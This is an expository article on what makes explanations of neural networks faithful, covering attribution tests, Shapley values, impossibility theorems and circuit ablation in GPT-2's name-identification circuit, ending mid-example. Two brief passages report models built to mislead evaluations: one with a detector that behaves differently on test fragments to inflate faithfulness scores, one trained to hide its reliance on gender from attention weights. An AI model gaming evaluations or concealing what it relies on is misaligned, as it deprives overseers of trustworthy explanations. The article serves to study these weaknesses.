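# What makes explanations of neural networks faithful, and whether faithfulness needs a declared purpose

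## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful?

An explanation of a neural network is faithful if it accurately describes how the network produces its behaviour. Later work often uses the definition in Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which says that a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". (NLP is natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with text.) Few researchers dispute this definition, but it is hard to turn into a test. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2022), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, reviewed more than 110 methods for explaining language models and found that the field had no consistent formal definition of faithfulness. Researchers mostly define it by whichever test they use.

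Faithfulness matters whenever somebody uses an explanation as evidence. In the United States, a lender who turns down a loan application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. If a network made the decision, the lender could easily send reasons that sound sensible but played no part in it. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), both the rules and their purpose require the actual reasons. A doctor who wants to know whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant signs also needs the model's actual reasons.

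### Inside a network

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers. The first layer takes the input as a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear rule and passes the new list to the next layer. The last layer gives the output. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The activations are the numbers that the network computes at some internal point while it processes an input, so they vary with the input. A neuron is a single entry in the list that a layer produces.

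Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process, but training finds the weights, so nobody writes down the steps that a trained network follows. Those steps can be quite unlike what a person would do. Their example is a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, a technique for working with waves. Researchers understood the network's method only afterwards. Examining neurons one at a time doesn't help much, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations (a pattern spread over many neurons).

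Most of the networks that matter here are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer reads this list, computes something and adds the result back in, so the list is a running total, called the residual stream. The layers contain two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so a head at the last word can use information from a much earlier one. Numbers called attention weights set how much information it takes from each position. MLP layers are small, plain networks that work on each position separately. At the end, the transformer converts the running total at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher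 a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce that token next.

### Four kinds of explanation

Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, asked their language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered "Austin". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses this case at length. An explanation of the answer could take one of four forms.

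- A ranking of input features gives each word a score for how much it mattered to the answer. "Dallas" and "capital" might come out on top.
- A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly carries out the behaviour: these attention heads, those MLP layers, and the routes between them.
- A proposed algorithm is a procedure in human terms, together with a claim about where in the network each step happens. Here it might be "find the state, then find the state's capital".
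- A description of a feature gives the meaning of some piece of the network's internal state, such as "active when the text concerns Texas". A person may attach such a label to a direction that another model has learned to pick out, or a language model may write the description itself.

These claims differ greatly in strength. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) splits a mechanistic explanation into two parts, *what* algorithm the network runs and *where* in the network it runs. A circuit on its own shows where the algorithm runs. A ranking of words shows neither, and someone could get the ranking exactly right without knowing what the network did with the word "Dallas". Rankings are still popular because they link a prediction to visible parts of the text, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that most methods for producing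 them need no change to the model.

### Convincing people is something else

Jacovi and Goldberg mainly objected that researchers kept confusing faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. An explanation can easily have one without the other. For example, a component trained on explanations written by people can write explanations for another model's predictions. It will learn to produce similar explanations, but nothing in that training ties them to what the other model does. A judge using the model to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend might take such an explanation for the model's reasoning, with legal consequences. For Jacovi and Goldberg, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since nobody in the courtroom has any reason to doubt it.

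Asking people whether an explanation is right doesn't establish that it is faithful, because people who could tell would already understand the model and need no explanation. They instead judge whether the explanation fits their own idea of how to do the task. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, and an explanation according to which the model relies mainly on words like "the" and "a" rather than "awesome" or "great". This explanation looks absurd and may be wrong, but it may also be correct if the model has picked up an accidental pattern in its training data. An auditor would want to know about such a pattern, but would miss it by rejecting implausible explanations.

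An explanation can also err in the opposite direction, by leaving out something the model relies on, and someone can cause this deliberately. In an experiment that Lyu and colleagues recount, Pruthi and others trained a model to put very little attention weight on words such as "he" and "she" while it still relied on gender. Anyone who read the attention weights as an explanation would have concluded that the model was unbiased.

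An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights words in the input as the ones that mattered to a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is right and make better decisions, even though the highlights are made up. Sun lists utility, meaning whether an explanation helps a user reach a goal, as a separate quality alongside faithfulness and plausibility, and this example gives a reason to separate them.

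Faithfulness also differs from understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, follow a common view in the philosophy of science that someone understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. Faithfulness requires only the accuracy, so at first it seems to be a relation between an explanation and a network that doesn't involve a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg complicated this picture in a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), which traced some failures of explanation to how well the user understands the model's reasoning, not to how convincing the explanation is. A reader who takes a highlighted word to mean more than the method can support will form a false belief, even if every score is correct.

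### Same outputs, different steps

The phrase "how the network produces its behaviour" is also ambiguous. It could mean which outputs the network gives for which inputs, or the steps in between. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and mechanistically faithful if the steps it describes match the network's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call mechanistic faithfulness "explanatory faithfulness" and define it, roughly, by how closely the explanation's intermediate states track the network's activations.

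Sorting illustrates the difference. Bubble sort goes through a list from left to right, swaps any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats until a pass makes no swaps. Selection sort finds the smallest number and swaps it into first place, then finds the smallest of the rest and swaps it into second place, and so on. Both turn 3, 2, 4, 1 into 1, 2, 3, 4, and they agree on every other list too, so the explanation "it runs selection sort" correctly predicts every output of a machine that runs bubble sort. But the explanation is false, because after one pass the machine holds 2, 3, 1, 4, whereas selection sort would hold 1, 2, 4, 3.

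The two procedures give the same output on every ordinary input, but we can also reveal the difference by changing a number partway through. Suppose we stop each one after its first pass and overwrite the first number with a 9. Bubble sort keeps comparing neighbours, moves the 9 to the end and returns 1, 3, 4, 9. Selection sort never revisits the first position, so it returns 9, 2, 3, 4.

Lyu and colleagues use sorting algorithms to challenge one of three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified, without endorsing them, in the way people test explanations. The first, which is the one they challenge, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If that were true, a method that gave different explanations for two models with identical outputs would have to be unfaithful. But the models may work differently, as two sorting algorithms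 can, so the method may still be faithful. Part of the assumption survives, because an explanation that leads to different predictions from the model's must have something wrong or missing. Matching predictions, however, don't establish that the explanation describes the model's mechanism. The second assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if it reasons similarly about them. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently of the rest. Rankings of input features depend on this third assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg concede has been justifiably criticized.

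This puzzle seems to extend beyond textbook algorithms. A research summary from IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes networks that learned different mathematical procedures despite having the same task, the same training data and architectures from the same broad family.

This confusion also caused a public dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that approximated its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that this does not follow. Age and criminal history both correlate with race in the data, so a model can use race to reproduce the predictions of a system that does not use it. Rudin argues only that even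 a close approximation of COMPAS's scores cannot show whether COMPAS depends on race, and does not claim to know that it ignores race.

### What an explanation leaves out

If matching outputs is too weak a standard, the strictest alternative would require an explanation to reproduce every step of the network's computation exactly. A copy of the network would meet this standard. Lyu and colleagues note that a copy of all the weights would be perfectly faithful but not at all plausible to any audience. Rudin similarly argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need both.

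Researchers already have a copy of the network. They can know every weight, repeat every experiment exactly and change any activation they like, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi rightly find it strange that this knowledge brings so little understanding. In their account, the copy lacks compression. An explanation has to be shorter than the thing it explains, by exploiting some regularity in it. It also has to be short in a way that helps someone, because a compressed version of a document, such as a zip file, explains nothing about the document.

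An explanation can leave out too much. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, observe that one could describe any component of a network as "a mathematical function", which would be true but useless. Rudin gives a less extreme example of an image classifier whose heat maps of important regions look essentially the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The maps show which regions matter to the network's output, but not what about those regions would make the picture a dog or a musical instrument.

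Any useful explanation therefore sits somewhere between the copy and the platitude. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that faithfulness has to come in degrees. They argue that an interpretation is an approximation, so it loses information and will depart from the model's actual reasoning on some inputs. Critics can always find such an input and declare the method unfaithful, and they were doing so with one method after another. Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and would prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. A method might, perhaps, be faithful enough for judging film reviews but not for answering questions. They want a way to say when a method is "sufficiently faithful to be useful in practice".

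The conclusion is sensible, but the argument for it doesn't quite separate losing information from getting something wrong. A road map that omits footpaths can still show the roads correctly, and it misleads only a walker who assumes it shows every route.

Whether an explanation is faithful can depend on which details it is meant to capture. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) represents bubble sort as a causal network with a variable for each small step, then supposes that nobody cares how each pass works inside. Removing those inner variables leaves only the list as it stands after each pass. This shorter account is still true of the machine, and it still rules out selection sort, which leaves different lists after its passes. If nobody cares about the passes either, all that remains is that a list goes in and a sorted list comes out, which is true of both algorithms. So "it runs selection sort"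 is a false explanation of the bubble-sort machine if the passes count, but it gets nothing wrong if only the outputs count.

Researchers disagree about how far faithfulness depends on the researcher's choices. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which a good external explanation has to match, though they grant that the right level of precision depends on what the interpreter wants to do. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts, and would choose between divisions according to the researcher's goals. Some recent definitions leave part of the standard open. Gauderis and colleagues ask for faithfulness up to a threshold that the user specifies, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines it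 relative to a chosen set of interventions and a tolerance for error. Shanklin and colleagues examine tests that rank the same explanations in opposite orders, and conclude that the choice of test is not neutral.

Somebody therefore has to decide what an explanation may leave out, unless the network's own structure determines it. That person could be the researcher who writes the explanation or the loan applicant who has to rely on it. If a person decides, do they have to declare a purpose before testing starts for "faithful" to have a definite meaning? The purpose could be the behaviour to cover, the questions to answer or the practical use.

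## How are rankings of input features tested?

Attribution methods rank input features, such as pixels or words. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explaining models. Attribution was the most popular kind of explanation. Of the respondents, 70.6% had used it, with 16 different techniques between them. Nearly a quarter of all respondents either had not checked whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were.

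The simplest attribution method takes the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when one input changes very slightly. Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the input's value. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between each input's real and baseline values. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the network's outputs on them, and fits a simple model to the results.

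Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the input features. They join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the output when it joins. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order of joining. The popular software package SHAP estimates these values. Someone has to decide what the network receives in place of a feature that hasn't joined yet. Other methods need similar decisions, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

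### Deleting the top-ranked words

If a ranking is right, deleting the words at the top should hurt the prediction, and keeping only those words should preserve it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two scores for text classifiers. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction when it reads the text x, and let r be the top-ranked words. Then:

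comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.3 if the word "awesome" is deleted, and to 0.85 if every other word is deleted instead. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.6, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. A ranking doesn't set how many words to delete, so DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and average the results.

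They also score random rankings as a baseline. On film reviews, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.187, against 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random rankings. On reports of clinical trials, attention weights agreed far better than LIME with the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is perfect). But the attention weights' comprehensiveness was −0.002, about the same as for random rankings. The attention weights therefore looked plausible, but this test gave no evidence that they were faithful.

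The test can also miss words that matter. If a review contains both "awesome" and "great", and either is enough for the model to classify the review as positive, deleting one of them doesn't change the classification, even though the model responds to both.

### Inputs the network never saw

A deeper problem with deletion is that it produces inputs unlike the whole examples the network learned from, such as a review with a fifth of its words missing or a photograph with a grey square in it. The network's output may change because the input is strange, not because it has lost the information in the missing part. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, fill the gap with a blurred copy of the same region to keep the picture closer to natural ones. This probably helps, but a photograph with one blurred patch is still unusual.

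Someone who wants good scores can exploit this. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a detector that distinguishes whole texts from the fragments used in testing, so that the model can behave differently on the fragments. On the clinical-trial reports, comprehensiveness rose from 0.13 to 0.61 for attention weights and from 0.05 to 0.65 for random rankings, while the model's performance on the task stayed the same. A random ranking can't have become faithful, so the score must depend heavily on how the model processes inputs that would never occur in ordinary use.

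Hooker and others delete the top-ranked inputs from the data and train a new network on what remains. DeYoung and colleagues contrast this method, called ROAR, with their own. The new network is trained on incomplete examples, so they are familiar to it when it is tested, and a fall in accuracy should mean that the deleted inputs carried useful information.

However, retraining the model after deleting inputs tests whether the remaining inputs can replace the deleted ones, not whether the original model relied on them. Suppose a model has two inputs, x1 and x2, and outputs x1. In the data, x2 is always a copy of x1. The correct ranking puts x1 first, since the model ignores x2. If we delete x1 and retrain, the new model can learn to output x2 without losing accuracy, so the test counts x1 as unimportant. This test would help somebody deciding which measurements to collect, but not a rejected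 loan applicant who wants to know about the model that rejected them.

### Randomising the network instead

Another approach changes the network instead of the input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, studied attribution for images, where the scores form a heat map called a saliency map. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. A map that explains what the network learned should change when the learned weights are replaced. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

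Gradients passed the randomisation test, as did GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer to find important regions. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. A bird's outline stayed visible in the map after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the ranking of pixels by signed score lost its correlation with the original almost immediately, which anyone judging by eye would have missed.

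Later work has made both passing and failing the randomisation test harder to interpret. Binder and colleagues showed that maps of pure noise get excellent scores, because two noisy maps have almost nothing in common. They also found good reasons for a faithful map to stay partly the same after a layer is randomised. In one image network, connections that skip over layers carried so much of the signal that the outputs before and after randomising a layer remained correlated. If the network still behaves similarly, its explanation should be similar too. Guided Backpropagation even scored better than gradients and Integrated Gradients on a deletion test, although deletion has its own problems, so this result isn't conclusive.

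The result also depends on the task and network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses images with several objects, only one of which determines the label, and finds that Guided Backpropagation passes. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), for every method except GradCAM, randomisation changed the maps more in a large network than in a smaller one of the same design. Researchers still run the test, but *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, treats it only as a complementary check. This seems right, because a map that stays the same while the network's behaviour changes completely can't be explaining that behaviour, but a map that does change may still be wrong.

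### Two Shapley values for one model

None of these tests determines what the scores should mean. In the earlier example, the model outputs x1, and x2 is always a copy of x1. If both inputs are 1 and the average output over the data is 0, how should we divide the credit for the output of 1 between them?

To calculate Shapley values, we need the expected output when only some inputs are present. If only x2 is present, we have to fill in x1. We can ignore its correlation with x2 and draw x1 from all the data, which gives an average of 0. Or we can preserve the correlation by drawing x1 only from cases where x2 is 1, and then x1 must also be 1.

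| Inputs present | Expected output, correlation broken | Expected output, correlation respected |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two inputs can join in either order. If we break the correlation between them, x1 adds 1 and x2 adds 0 in both orders, so their credits are 1 and 0. If we keep the correlation, whichever input joins first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each gets an average credit of 0.5.

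Both answers had critics before Chen, Janizek and colleagues tried to reconcile them in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). Janzing and others, and Sundararajan and Najmi, objected that respecting correlations gives credit to features the model never uses. Frye and others objected that breaking correlations means running the model on "impossible data points", such as x1 = 0 with x2 = 1, a problem deletion also has. Kumar and others thought that having two incompatible versions was itself a serious problem for Shapley values.

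Chen and colleagues reply that the right version of Shapley values depends on the application. In their first example, a model predicted whether borrowers would default, and each applicant replaced their features with average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from Shapley values that break correlations. Their second example used real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Shapley values that respect correlations found more of the 40 genes, because the model had picked some genes out of correlated groups and ignored others that mattered.

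The loan experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because its test could hardly have favoured the other version of Shapley values. In a linear model, a feature's correlation-breaking Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the score changes when the applicant sets that feature to the average. Real applicants also can't always change one feature at a time, since a higher income usually lowers the ratio of debt to income.

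I think the two versions also differ in how much they reveal about the model. A second model that outputs x2 instead of x1 would agree with the first on every input that ever occurs. Respecting the correlation gives both models credits of 0.5 and 0.5, while breaking it gives 1 and 0 for the first model and 0 and 1 for the second. Only breaking the correlation shows which input a model reads, and it does so by trying inputs that never occur. Chen and colleagues themselves recommend it for most explanations of models. The gene example is about biology, and the model is a tool for studying it. So the application does decide which version to use, but partly because it decides whether we are explaining the model at all.

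Another option, from *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), is to assign credit by what would happen if someone intervened in the real world to set a feature to its value. The result depends on which features cause which. If x2 copies x1, setting x2 does nothing to x1, so x1 gets a credit of 1 and x2 gets 0. If x1 copies x2, setting x2 also sets x1, so each gets 0.5, although the model hasn't changed.

### Impossibility results

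Even if we agree on how to calculate the scores, users may be unable to infer what they want from them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

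The difficulty appears even with one feature. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. Model A outputs its input. Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily to 1 as the input goes from 0.5 to 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so any complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both. Yet a slightly higher input would raise A's output and lower B's. If the feature were income and a higher output meant a better chance of getting a loan, an applicant couldn't tell from the score whether earning more would help.

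The general theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain each local behaviour that the user wants to tell apart, joined to simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks satisfy this.

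A rule that uses the scores to decide between two local behaviours has a specificity and a sensitivity, each measured on the worst-case model. Specificity is how reliably the rule accepts the first behaviour when the first is true, and sensitivity is how reliably it rejects the first when the second is true. By the theorem, specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity for any such rule, so none does better than random guessing in the worst case.

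Trained networks needn't resemble the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets. They tested how well each method could tell whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest instead changing the feature many times and seeing how the model's output changes. About 20,000 runs would be enough to detect reliably whether ten watermark pixels affect a model whose output can't change too quickly. This approach works only if the user has first said what they want to know.

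Some later papers misstate the theorem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP has both. The theorem instead limits what a user can conclude from the scores.

More recent results show when those limits are less strict. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider methods that are complete and linear and assign zero to unused features. They prove that, under some smoothness conditions, all such methods stay close to a version of Gradient × Input when the model has little curvature. They conclude that these requirements are too restrictive. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask whether an explanation narrows down the model's predictions on other inputs. SHAP does this if we know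 that the model is a shallow decision tree, but not if we know only that it is a decision tree. A score can therefore be informative when the user already knows that the model is simple.

Caraker and colleagues prove that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable when someone retrains the model, and complete, by which they mean that it ranks every feature without ties. When two features are interchangeable, some training runs favour one and some the other. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the scores over many retrained models and reporting ties. In our example, if half the retrained models output x1 and half output x2, the average credits are 0.5 and 0.5, the same as when we respect the correlation. The average describes the data and the training process well, but a rejected applicant was dealing with one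 model, and a ranking can be faithful to that model even if retraining would reverse it.

### Scoring features inside the network

All of these Shapley values depend only on a network's inputs and outputs. Two networks that compute the same function would therefore get the same values, even if they compute it in different ways, as bubble sort and selection sort do. To get closer to the mechanism, researchers can score internal features instead. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to rebuild a network's activations from a few features in a large learned dictionary. The autoencoder had 32,768 features and took its input from one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model.

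In one experiment, researchers trained small classifiers to predict from features inside GPT-2 whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution. They then changed the features in GPT-2 and measured how much its preference between "wonderful" and "awful" shifted. Across 116 features, SHAP's scores correlated weakly with the size of the shift (0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network) and had no detectable correlation with its direction. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input agreed with one another much better than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that any of them is faithful.

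Averaging explains part of the failure on direction. In a linear classifier, the sign of a feature's SHAP score depends on whether the feature is more or less active than usual, so the scores largely cancel when averaged over many sentences. Scores for individual sentences did better. The experiment also compares two different systems, because SHAP explained the added classifiers while the interventions measured GPT-2's behaviour. A classifier may rely on features that GPT-2 barely uses when it chooses between "wonderful" and "awful", in which case SHAP could describe the classifier correctly and still fail the test.

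## How is the faithfulness of a circuit measured?

To test a circuit, researchers usually switch off everything outside it and check whether the network still shows the behaviour. This resembles keeping only the top-ranked words of a text, but with network components instead of words. It has the same difficulty, since something must replace the missing parts.

### A circuit for choosing a name

The most studied circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 Small completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. "John" is the subject and appears twice. Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI.

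Wang and colleagues made their prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Some prompts mention the indirect object first, as in the example. This order is called ABBA, where A is the indirect object and B is the subject. Others mention the subject first, which gives BABA. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 Small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time. The logit difference, which is the indirect object's logit minus the subject's, averaged 3.56.

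A simple algorithm would solve the task: find all the names so far, remove any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. According to Wang and colleagues, 26 of the model's 144 attention heads do roughly this. (A head "attends to" a word when it takes information from that word's position.) Three kinds of head do most of the work:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has already occurred.
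- S-inhibition heads act at the last word, where the model has to make its prediction. They attend to the second "John" and make the name mover heads attend less to "John". The S stands for "subject".
- Name mover heads also act at the last word. They copy whichever name they attend to, which is normally "Mary", into the output.

The circuit has four more kinds of attention head. Previous token heads and induction heads together provide another way to detect the repeated name. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to. Backup name movers take over if the ordinary name movers are missing.

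Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. They ran the model on an IOI prompt, but replaced what one head sent along one route with what it would have sent on a prompt with three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, that route mattered. They first found the heads that act directly on the output, then the heads that influence those heads, and so on. They also checked what individual heads do. For example, if a name mover attended fully to a name, its output would put that name among the five most likely tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

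### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone by ablating every head outside it. Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on its usual value. They instead replaced each output with its average over prompts that had the same templates but three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These averages preserve information about the grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but remove information about which name appears twice.

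The score is the logit difference recovered. Let M(x) be the full model's logits on prompt x, and F(x) its logits when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Then:

logit difference recovered = 100% × (F(x)correct − F(x)incorrect) / (M(x)correct − M(x)incorrect)

Here "correct" means the indirect object and "incorrect" means the subject. At 100%, the circuit prefers the right name as strongly as the model does. Above 100%, its preference is stronger than the model's, and below zero it prefers the wrong name. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts before dividing. The circuit's average was 3.10 and the model's was 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's difference. This doesn't mean that they explained 87% of the mechanism or that the circuit was right on 87% of prompts.

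Wang and colleagues also required a circuit to be complete, because a faithful circuit can leave out part of what the model uses. For example, if a model contains two copies of a mechanism and either copy can do the job, a circuit with only one copy would be faithful but would leave out the other. In a complete circuit, if we remove the same heads from the circuit and from the model, their logit differences should stay close, whichever of the circuit's heads we remove. There are too many combinations to test them all. Removing random sets of heads, or all the heads of one kind, produced only small gaps. But a search for the worst cases found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete.

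Their third criterion, minimality, excludes unnecessary heads. For each head in the circuit, there should be some set of other heads such that, once those are removed, removing this head as well noticeably changes performance. All 26 heads passed, though for some the change was only about 1% of the model's logit difference.

Faithfulness alone can favor a less complete circuit, which is why the extra criteria matter. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers, among other heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was 0.46 away. This can happen when omissions cancel out, because some missing heads would have raised the logit difference and others would have lowered it. The simpler circuit did much worse than the full one when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole kinds of head.

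Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause errors. They took a prompt in which John and Mary visit a shop and John then gives someone milk, and added a sentence about Mary in the middle, so that both names appeared twice. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit. The test is still useful evidence, because it runs the whole model and doesn't require choosing an ablation.

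### Six choices in an ablation test

The 87% may depend on the test as well as the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that researchers make when they ablate part of a transformer.

| Choice | Options | In the 87% test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, attention heads, neurons or features | Attention heads |
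| Component | Nodes (such as whole heads), edges (connections between two nodes) or full paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Value | Zero, random noise, an average, or the value from another input | Average |
| Token positions | All positions, or particular ones | Particular ones |
| Direction | Run a normal prompt and remove information, or run an altered prompt and restore information | Remove |
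| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside |

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two had made all six choices the same way. Some of these choices change what the test can establish. Removing information from everything outside the circuit tests whether the circuit is enough for the task, while removing it from the circuit tests whether the model needs the circuit. Running an altered prompt and restoring the circuit's normal activations also tests whether the circuit is enough, but less strictly, because the restored information can flow through connections outside the circuit.

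The granularity of the ablation also affects the score. Wang and colleagues got their 87% without ablating any MLP layers, and the model can't do the task if all the MLP layers after the first are knocked out. The 87% therefore measures the performance of 26 heads together with every MLP layer in the model.

Miller and colleagues then changed the IOI test one choice at a time. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes, which leaves every connection between the 26 heads in place, including those the explanation doesn't mention. Ablating edges also removes the unmentioned connections, so it should test the explanation better. With this change the score went up, and the median was well over 100%, which means that the circuit as described preferred the right name more strongly than the model did.

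Using activations from a single three-name prompt instead of averages (resample ablation, which uses interchange interventions) gave lower scores, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Miller and colleagues also got consistently lower scores when they ablated at every token position instead of distinguishing the positions that the circuit specifies. The score rose steadily as more prompts were included in the averages. Wang and colleagues had used about seven for each template.

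Another of their cases helps explain why resample ablation can give such different results. It concerns a circuit for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. If we replace every activation in the model with an average, the model gets about a third of the answers right, as it would by guessing. If we use activations from an athlete in a different sport, it gets none right, because those activations contain a specific wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation. That score would be a misleading measure of how much the circuit does, though it doesn't refute the circuit's discoverers, who only wanted to find where the model recalls the fact.

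The choice of prompts also affects faithfulness scores. Miller and colleagues found higher scores on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), an IOI circuit found using ABBA prompts scored 0.87 on ABBA prompts but 0.54 on BABA prompts, where 1 means full recovery. A circuit found using BABA prompts scored 0.93 and 0.94 on the same two prompt types. So a circuit named after a whole task may cover only one word order.

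### Two ways to take an average

After making all six choices, researchers still have to combine the results from different prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2.

- If we average first, the circuit's mean is 2 and the model's is 2.5, so the circuit recovers 80%.
- If we divide first, the circuit recovers 50% on one prompt and 200% on the other, which averages to 125%.

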